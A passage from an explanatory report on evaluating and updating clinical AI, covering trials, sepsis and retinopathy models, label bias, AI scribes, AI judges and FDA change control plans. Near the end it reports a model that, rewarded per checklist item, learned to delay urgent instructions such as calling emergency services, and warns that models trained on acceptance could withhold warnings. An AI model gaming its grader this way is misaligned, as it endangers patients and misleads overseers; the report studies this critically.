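| Program that measures heart volume as specialists do | Yes, if doctors already use the measurement | Accuracy on varied patients and scanners |
| Program that reads retinal photographs in place of a specialist | Yes, for disease the specialist would also find | Prospective accuracy study in ordinary clinics, with a check that patients reach treatment |
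| Mammography software that finds additional cancers | Only partly | Randomised trial that counts interval cancers |
| Sepsis alert | Not for patients whom doctors do not yet suspect | Randomised trial or randomised introduction |
| Chatbot that advises the public | No, because users may misunderstand or ignore it | Experiment with users, then a trial of what they do when ill |

### The cost of waiting

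The strictest evidence requirements would delay useful products as well as useless ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly judged rules could keep helpful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost, but the concern is reasonable. In Europe, the number of new radiology products fell from 44 in 2020 to four in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues think stricter regulation was one likely cause, along with a crowded market that attracted fewer investors.

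Early adoption has costs too. Americans spent heavily for years on older mammography software that brought no clear benefit.

Whether it is worth waiting for a trial before using a product depends partly on how long the product lasts. Suppose a tool is equally likely to prevent 100 deaths a year or to cause 50, and only a trial can show which. Using it at once saves an average of 25 lives a year. If hospitals wait for a one-year trial and then adopt the tool only if it helps, they save no one in the first year but an average of 50 lives a year after that. The totals are equal after two years, and waiting is better from then on. But waiting saves no one if a new version replaces the tool after one year and the trial's result does not apply to the new version.

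Language models change quickly, and *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* warns that conclusions about a particular model may not last long. Analysis and publication can take longer than enrolling and following patients. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks, but published almost 11 months after enrolment ended. Faster analysis and reporting would shorten such a delay without weakening the evidence. The MASAI trial had to take much longer, because interval cancers take two years to appear.

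### Evidence scaled to risk

One compromise is to ask for more evidence where more could go wrong. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach in principle. The discussion paper is a non-binding request for views, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

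The two criteria are sensible but incomplete. A program that only advises a doctor ranks low on independence, even if doctors nearly always follow it. The second criterion covers only wrong outputs, but correct ones can also do harm, for instance by finding a cancer that would never have made the patient ill. A regulator could also ask, as Lord, Irwig and Simes do, whether treatment is known to help the people the device will identify.

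Abulibdeh and colleagues propose stages instead. A manufacturer would test its device on varied past data before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and afterwards run a trial measuring patient outcomes in at least 2,000 people. The order makes sense, but the sample sizes do not suit every product. With 1,000 patients in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.6%. If the outcome affects only 2% of patients, as treatment failure did in Kenya, the rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for the same chance of detection. Few AI systems are likely to have such large effects. Requiring 2,000 patients for each of the 1,357 devices would take 2.7 million participants, many of them to test measuring tools that do not need a trial.

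Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer produces confirmatory data. This would let patients use a promising device early while giving the company a strong reason to study it. The deadline would have to cover all versions of a product, or a company could reset it with each update.

### Randomisation built into record systems

Trials cost less when the software that delivers the AI also randomly assigns who gets it. In the Kenyan trial, the record system showed AI Consult only to randomly chosen clinicians. The researchers still had to phone patients, because the records did not show who had failed to recover.

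The main advantage is scale. At the Kenyan trial's pace, its 16 clinics would take about three years to enrol the roughly 130,000 patients needed to detect a modest effect. The model would be long out of date by then. About 215 similar clinics could enrol that many patients in 12 weeks.

American record systems already reach enough hospitals to test a model by introducing it in random order. Epic's customers, for example, have moved to version 2 of its sepsis model at different times. Had they switched in random order, researchers could have compared deaths under the two versions at little extra cost, without withholding version 2 for longer than an ordinary rollout does. This design works best for outcomes that hospitals already record, such as deaths and admissions. It is less suitable for pain or for illnesses that patients treat at home, and hospitals have to agree on the schedule before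 they start.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The remaining compromise is to decide in advance when a trial of one version of a product counts as evidence for the next. The FDA's 510(k) route already lets a new product rely on evidence from an earlier one, called the predicate, but if nobody tested whether the predicate helped patients, there is no evidence of benefit to rely on.

Under a better rule, the developer would run each new version on stored data from a trial in which an earlier version had succeeded, and compare the two. If the new version flagged nearly the same patients, and staff saw the output in the same form and acted on it at the same threshold, the trial's result should still hold. If it found additional patients, the developer would need evidence that treatment helps them. For example, Transpara version 2.1 improved on the version used in the MASAI trial for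 cancers found at screening, but not for interval cancers. That comparison supports using the newer version for the same task, but doesn't show that it would reduce interval cancers.

Manufacturers already update their AI products. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* identified 69 AI products for detection, diagnosis or triage in the FDA's database as of June 2022, including eight improved versions that manufacturers had resubmitted. The FDA can also approve some changes in advance.

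Such a rule is harder to apply to language models, because two versions can recommend the same treatment in different words. If the new version writes longer answers or sounds more certain, doctors may follow it more often, including when it is wrong. Testing the model on stored cases would not reveal this. A developer could give a few dozen clinicians written cases with answers from both versions, including some wrong answers, and measure how often they follow each version's advice. That would take weeks, and a large difference would be a good reason to run a new trial.

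## How results are used to revise data, labels and training

Developers and hospitals use validation results to decide whether to adopt a system and to improve it. A developer may correct the training data or labels and retrain the model. A hospital may move the alert threshold or change who answers the alerts. The IMDRF's 2017 text, which the FDA issued as guidance, describes clinical evaluation as "iterative and continuous" and encourages manufacturers to modify software based on its performance in real use. Each change produces a new version, which also needs testing.

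### From a failure to a repair

A team collects failures, traces each one to a cause and chooses a repair. It then tests the revised system on cases not used in the revision, releases it and watches for new failures, which it handles the same way.

Doctors notice false alarms because they have to answer them, but they may never learn, and so never report, that a model failed to flag a patient. To find these missed cases, the team needs to review a random sample of patients the model did not flag. It also helps to record how often clinicians overrule the system. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) suggests that manufacturers look into frequent overrides even when technical monitoring indicates that the model is performing as expected.

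To trace a failure, the team has to reconstruct what happened. The draft recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, the software version, the time and what the user did, and keeping a history of where the training data came from and how they were changed. With these records, the team can tell whether the model made a poor prediction, clinicians ignored a good one, or the model based its prediction on faulty data.

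| Cause | Typical sign | Repair | Does the model need retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patients | Accuracy is low in a group that was rare in the training data | Collect more cases from that group, or exclude it from the intended use | Only if the group stays in the intended use |
| Wrong label | Experts who review the cases disagree with the recorded answers | Correct the labels, or predict a different outcome | Yes, unless only the test labels are wrong |
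| Treatment used as a predictor | Accuracy falls when investigators leave out scores from after treatment began | Remove the predictor | Yes |
| Bad threshold | The model ranks patients well, but staff get too many alerts or miss too many cases | Choose a new threshold using local data | No |
| Predicted risks too high or too low | Predicted and observed rates differ | Refit the link between the two | No |
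| Faulty data feed | A field is empty or mismatched at one site | Correct the connection | No |
| Poor workflow | Alerts are correct, but staff read them late or cannot act on them | Change who receives the alert, when it appears or what staff can do about it | No |

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 patients recorded as having sepsis who received antibiotics late. In 40 cases the model raised an alert in time, but nobody opened it. In 25 the score was just below the alert threshold. In 15 the software read an empty field instead of a blood test result. In 12 the model gave low scores to patients on chemotherapy, who were rare in the training data. The other eight patients did not actually have sepsis.

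Training the model on more chemotherapy patients would help in 12 of these cases. Lowering the threshold would help in 25, but it would also add false alarms, and staff who already leave alerts unopened might ignore more. The hospital would do better to correct the data feed and find someone to answer the alerts before changing the model. Penda Health made this kind of repair in Kenya when it moved its language model's checks earlier in the visit, before clinicians had explained their plan to the patient.

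The IMDRF draft allows for such repairs. It divides a product's life into eight steps, from planning to withdrawal. After evaluating real-world performance, a manufacturer can return to planning and then go straight to validation, without collecting new data or building a new model. The repair might be a change to the product's "labelling", which to regulators means the instructions and warnings that come with it, not the labels on training cases.

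### The redesign of Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a regression, which gives each predictor a weight and adds up the results. The weights were the same at every hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives three possible reasons for the model's poor results in outside tests. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, Epic had tested it against non-clinical labels, and it did not transfer well between hospitals.

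An invented example shows why the first of these matters. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, and doctors have already given antibiotics to 60 of them. A model that uses antibiotics as a predictor flags all 60 treated patients and 10 of the 40 untreated ones. After developers remove that predictor, the model flags 30 of the treated patients and 20 of the untreated ones. Sensitivity falls from 70% to 50%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would reject the change, even though the new model finds twice as many of the patients who still need treatment.

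Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how Mass General Brigham did this. Epic set the method, the predictors and the training settings. The health system matched each predictor to a field in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

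| Criticism of version 1 | Version 2 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics as a predictor | Accuracy barely falls when researchers count only scores from before antibiotic orders | The published list of predictors still includes medicines given, without specifying which |
| Labels that were not clinical | The model learns from Sepsis-3, which combines organ failure with orders for cultures and antibiotics | Sepsis that nobody suspects still goes unlabelled |
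| Poor transfer between hospitals | Each hospital can train the model on local data | Accuracy and suitable thresholds still vary widely between sites |

Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at all four health systems that compared them. Its AUROC at those systems ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

It is not clear which change produced the improvement, because Epic made several at once. All four health systems had trained the model locally, so their results do not measure how well it performs without local training. Epic could separate the causes by training versions that differ in only one respect, such as the label, and testing them all on the same patients.

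The redesign did not fix every problem. Most alerts are still false, and a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly all intensive care patients are seriously ill, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish between them.

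Neither study measured whether version 2 saves lives. An earlier before-and-after study of the original model reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. However, it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who had become more alert to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if just as many patients died.

Revising a model helps only the hospitals that install the new version, and in August 2025 more health care organisations were still using version 1 than version 2.

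### Predicting illness instead of cost

A wrong label can be hard to notice because a model may predict it accurately. Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and, because places are limited, use an algorithm to help choose who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm of this type, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, as judged by signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness.

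Care for two patients with equally severe diabetes and heart failure might cost $12,000 a year for the one who sees specialists often and $7,000 for the one who has trouble getting to a clinic. An algorithm that predicted both costs exactly would make no errors against its label, but it would still rank the second patient lower. With cost as the label, more training data would only improve predictions of cost.

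The label should be replaced with one that measures patients' health needs more directly, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Their estimate does not show how much the extra care would improve patients' health.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that the team was working with the algorithm's developer on the problem. Obermeyer hoped manufacturers would start running basic audits before using a product on patients, including checking that predictions are equally valid for different groups.

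A small sample can be enough for such a check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study, re-examined the same case using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, balanced between Black and white patients. It compared three possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) and reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased one. A developer could therefore compare labels before training a full model.

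The new label, a count of recorded conditions, may also understate how ill people are if they seldom see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses on record. The choice of predictors matters too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies this choice using the same case. For instance, distance from a clinic might help a model predict cost because people who live far away receive less care. If the developer has to keep cost as the label, adding that predictor could move those patients further down the list.

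### Settling labels by discussion

Sometimes developers have chosen the right outcome, but experts disagree about which patients have it. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues studied this problem in photographs of the retina in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). Three retina specialists separately graded each photograph for diabetic retinopathy on a five-point scale, from none to most advanced. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

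In the test set, the consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the specialists' first grades would have missed 25 of them (11.9%). Individual specialists caught 74% to 82% of the 210.

Specks of dust on the camera lens can look like signs of disease, and tiny bulges in the blood vessels are easy to overlook. The specialists also disagreed about whether some marks were bulges or small bleeds, which can determine whether the disease is graded as mild or moderate. When three specialists vote, two who overlook a mark outvote the one who saw it, but in a discussion that specialist can point it out to the others.

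Discussing all 1.6 million training photographs would have taken too long, so the researchers trained their model on ordinary grades. They used consensus grades for only 3,737 photographs, equal to about 0.22% of the training set, to choose settings such as image resolution and network design. They then measured the results on other patients. The table gives the AUROC for moderate or worse disease.

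| Labels used for the test | Original model | Same model with higher resolution | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The AUROC, measured against the consensus, rose from 0.942 to 0.986. The researchers also raised the resolution, changed the network and added training images, so better labels do not explain all of that gain. The labels' contribution is unknown because the researchers did not train otherwise identical models with and without consensus labels.

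The labels affected which changes seemed worth making, and a team with only majority votes might have dropped a useful one. When the researchers used majority votes, higher resolution appeared to improve the AUROC for detecting any disease, including mild cases, by only about 1%. When they used the consensus, the AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.984.

The consensus is still the opinion of three people, and the test photographs came from the same screening network that supplied much of the training data. Better labels also could not have solved the lighting and internet problems that affected Google's retinopathy system in Thai clinics.

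### How a test set loses its independence

Krause and colleagues used one set of photographs to guide their choices and another to measure the result. If a team uses the same cases for both, the score can rise even though the model has not improved.

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 400 cases, and every version has a true accuracy of 85%. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 88% on average, so the team will report a three-point improvement that does not exist. The exaggeration is smaller if the versions tend to make the same mistakes, as they usually do, and it falls to less than one point with 10,000 cases.

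Studying and correcting individual failures can distort the score more than choosing between versions. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the team corrects 40 of them, its accuracy on the 1,000 cases rises from 90% to 94%. Accuracy on new patients may rise much less, because some of the corrections will fit only the details of those 40 cases.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend deciding whether to release a version using cases that played no part in choosing it. Alternatively, the team can fix a protocol in advance that limits how much it learns from repeated tests. Replacing the cases regularly is not enough, because luck still inflates the score if the team uses the same fresh batch both to choose the best version and to report that version's score. Old cases remain useful for checking that repaired faults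 have not returned.

New patients give a hospital a constant supply of fresh cases. But when staff act on a model's output, they can change those patients' outcomes and labels, so an independent test may require hiding the output from staff for some patients.

### Training on what clinicians accept

AI scribes draft a clinician's notes from a recording of the consultation. The clinician corrects and signs each draft, which gives the developer a large supply of feedback. In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) propose using these corrections to measure how good a scribe is. Both work for Knowtex, which sells a scribe and trains it on the corrections.

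Their measure, called effort reduction, is the share of the draft that the clinician keeps:

effort reduction = content kept / content generated.

Knowtex's scribe scored 97.99% over more than a million signed notes in 13 specialties. Its lowest specialty score was 96.8%, in psychology and primary care.

One advantage of the proposal is that the reviewer was in the room with the patient and is responsible for the note. Clinicians already review the drafts, so it adds no extra work. A scribe is also meant to save clinicians work, and the amount of editing reflects that more directly than a draft's resemblance to a model answer.

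However, effort reduction is a poor measure of what a draft leaves out. Suppose a clinician deletes 10 words from a 500-word draft and adds 40 that were missing, including an instruction to call an ambulance if chest pain returns. Effort reduction is 490/500, or 98%, because additions count towards a separate measure of completeness. If the clinician deletes the same 10 words but doesn't notice the omission, effort reduction is still 98%, and the training data contain no sign of the mistake.

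Kang and Zhang acknowledge that clinicians can sign notes that contain errors. They say Knowtex checks the facts in a sample of signed notes, and they suggest measuring review time to detect clinicians who sign without reading. But they have not published the results of the fact checks, the completeness measure or the share of drafts that clinicians signed. They accept that without the completeness measure, readers cannot tell whether clinicians kept useful clinical content or standard phrases they never intended to change. The scribe also uses the signed note from a patient's previous visit, so an error that a clinician overlooks could reappear in the next draft.

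Kang and Zhang would extend the measure to treatment advice by counting a recommendation as accepted if the clinician acts on it. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult gives a strong reason not to train a model to maximise acceptance. Clinicians there often disregarded sound warnings, so the model could learn to withhold them. It could also learn to repeat bad advice, since even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

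### When an AI model grades another

Clinicians cannot independently check every note that AI scribes draft. One company's scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. So developers have begun to use AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish between judges that only report scores, those whose scores teams use to choose an output or version, and those whose scores serve as training labels or rewards. In the last two cases, errors the judge misses can carry over into the system.

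Judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight judge designs, which were good at detecting facts that researchers had added to a note or altered. When the researchers removed a fact, the judges were little better than chance at telling the shortened note from the original. Telling the judges to check for completeness did not help, but performance partly recovered when they checked each fact in the transcript against the note.

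Suppose a team compares two prompts (the written instructions given to a scribe) using a judge that detects every false statement but no omissions. Prompt B produces shorter notes than prompt A, with fewer false statements but more omissions. For simplicity, no note has both faults.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a false statement | 6% | 3% |
| Notes missing an important fact | 2% | 7% |
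| Notes the judge passes | 94% | 97% |
| Notes with neither fault | 92% | 90% |

The team chooses prompt B because it scored higher, and more than three times as many notes now lack an important fact, even though the team hasn't retrained any model. If the team also trains the scribe on the judge's scores, omissions may become even more common.

Revising a model to improve one measure can make its answers worse on another. In one study, a prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to a judge model, but the share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model tested. A judge from a different model family measured a reduction in overconfidence of only 13.1 points. In another study, researchers rewarded a model for each item it satisfied on a list of criteria. The model learned to delay the most important instruction, such as calling the emergency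 services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. On physicians' criteria it had not trained on, its answers were less appropriate than before training. The study did not measure harm to patients.

An AI judge can agree with clinicians on most outputs and still miss the unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example of 100 notes, five of which are unsafe. A judge that passes all 100 agrees with the clinicians on 95, and so does a judge that catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly flags five safe ones. A report on a judge therefore needs to include its sensitivity. In a study of advice for treating children, judges passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with each other more than with physicians.

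Abou Mrad and colleagues would still let developers use judges to find promising changes. They want clinicians to compare outputs from the old and new versions, without knowing which version produced which, on cases not used in development. The team should set the criteria for success beforehand. Changes that could do widespread harm and are hard to reverse would also need a prospective study in ordinary care.

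Some of this checking is feasible. If 1% of the notes a judge passes lack an important fact, a clinician who reads 300 of them at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading them takes 25 hours at five minutes a note. Comparing two versions requires many more notes. Clinicians would need to read about 2,300 from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in omissions from 1% to 2%.

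Kang and Zhang consider it a strength that Knowtex uses the same measurement to train and evaluate its scribe, but Abou Mrad and colleagues want the final test to be separate from whatever guided the revision. A separate test is much more convincing for claims about accuracy or safety, because if clinicians or judges overlook an error during training, an evaluation that uses the same measurement will probably miss it too. A company can train on clinicians' edits and still have independent clinicians check a random sample of signed notes.

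The evidence on judges is recent, and Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that 19 of their 66 references are preprints. Their recommendations are also untested. They found no prospective study that compared a model trained on judges' labels with one trained on clinicians' labels using an independent clinical measure.

### How regulators handle updates

In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application to the FDA. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application. Manufacturers might put off useful repairs if every update needed one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely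 effects. The guidance applies to the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes to market.

The maker of a mammography program, for example, might plan to retrain it each year on images from new scanners. The plan could require a test on mammograms the developers have never seen, and allow release only if sensitivity falls by no more than one percentage point and specificity does not fall. A version that met these conditions could go straight to clinics. A version that read ultrasound scans would be outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

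Setting the test in advance prevents a company from picking a favourable one after seeing the results. But a plan that tests only accuracy will not show whether radiologists respond differently to the new version. Small permitted losses could also add up. If sensitivity fell by one percentage point a year and the company compared each version only with the one before, the program could lose five points in five years without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this.

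Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that the FDA's guidance calls for sealed test data and a justified reference standard but sets no minimum standard for an AI judge. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the agency asks how developers should evaluate an AI supervisor, but does not say what evidence they need for a change that a judge selected. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change under their plan.

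The IMDRF's 2026 draft covers the same topics internationally, but it is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to use. It distinguishes customisation, in which a hospital chooses among settings the manufacturer has validated, from localisation, in which someone retrains the model on the hospital's own data. Either could be part of a change control plan in countries that allow such plans.

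Two hospitals with the same product may run different models after localisation, as users of Epic's version 2 do. The draft therefore recommends tracking versions at each site, writing instructions for each localised model and being able to return to an earlier version. It also suggests that manufacturers decide in advance how large a fall in performance, overall or in particular groups of patients, should trigger an investigation. The manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring but may depend on hospitals for much of the data.

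Localisation is hardest for small hospitals because they need separate patients for training and for an independent test, and they may have barely enough for the test alone.
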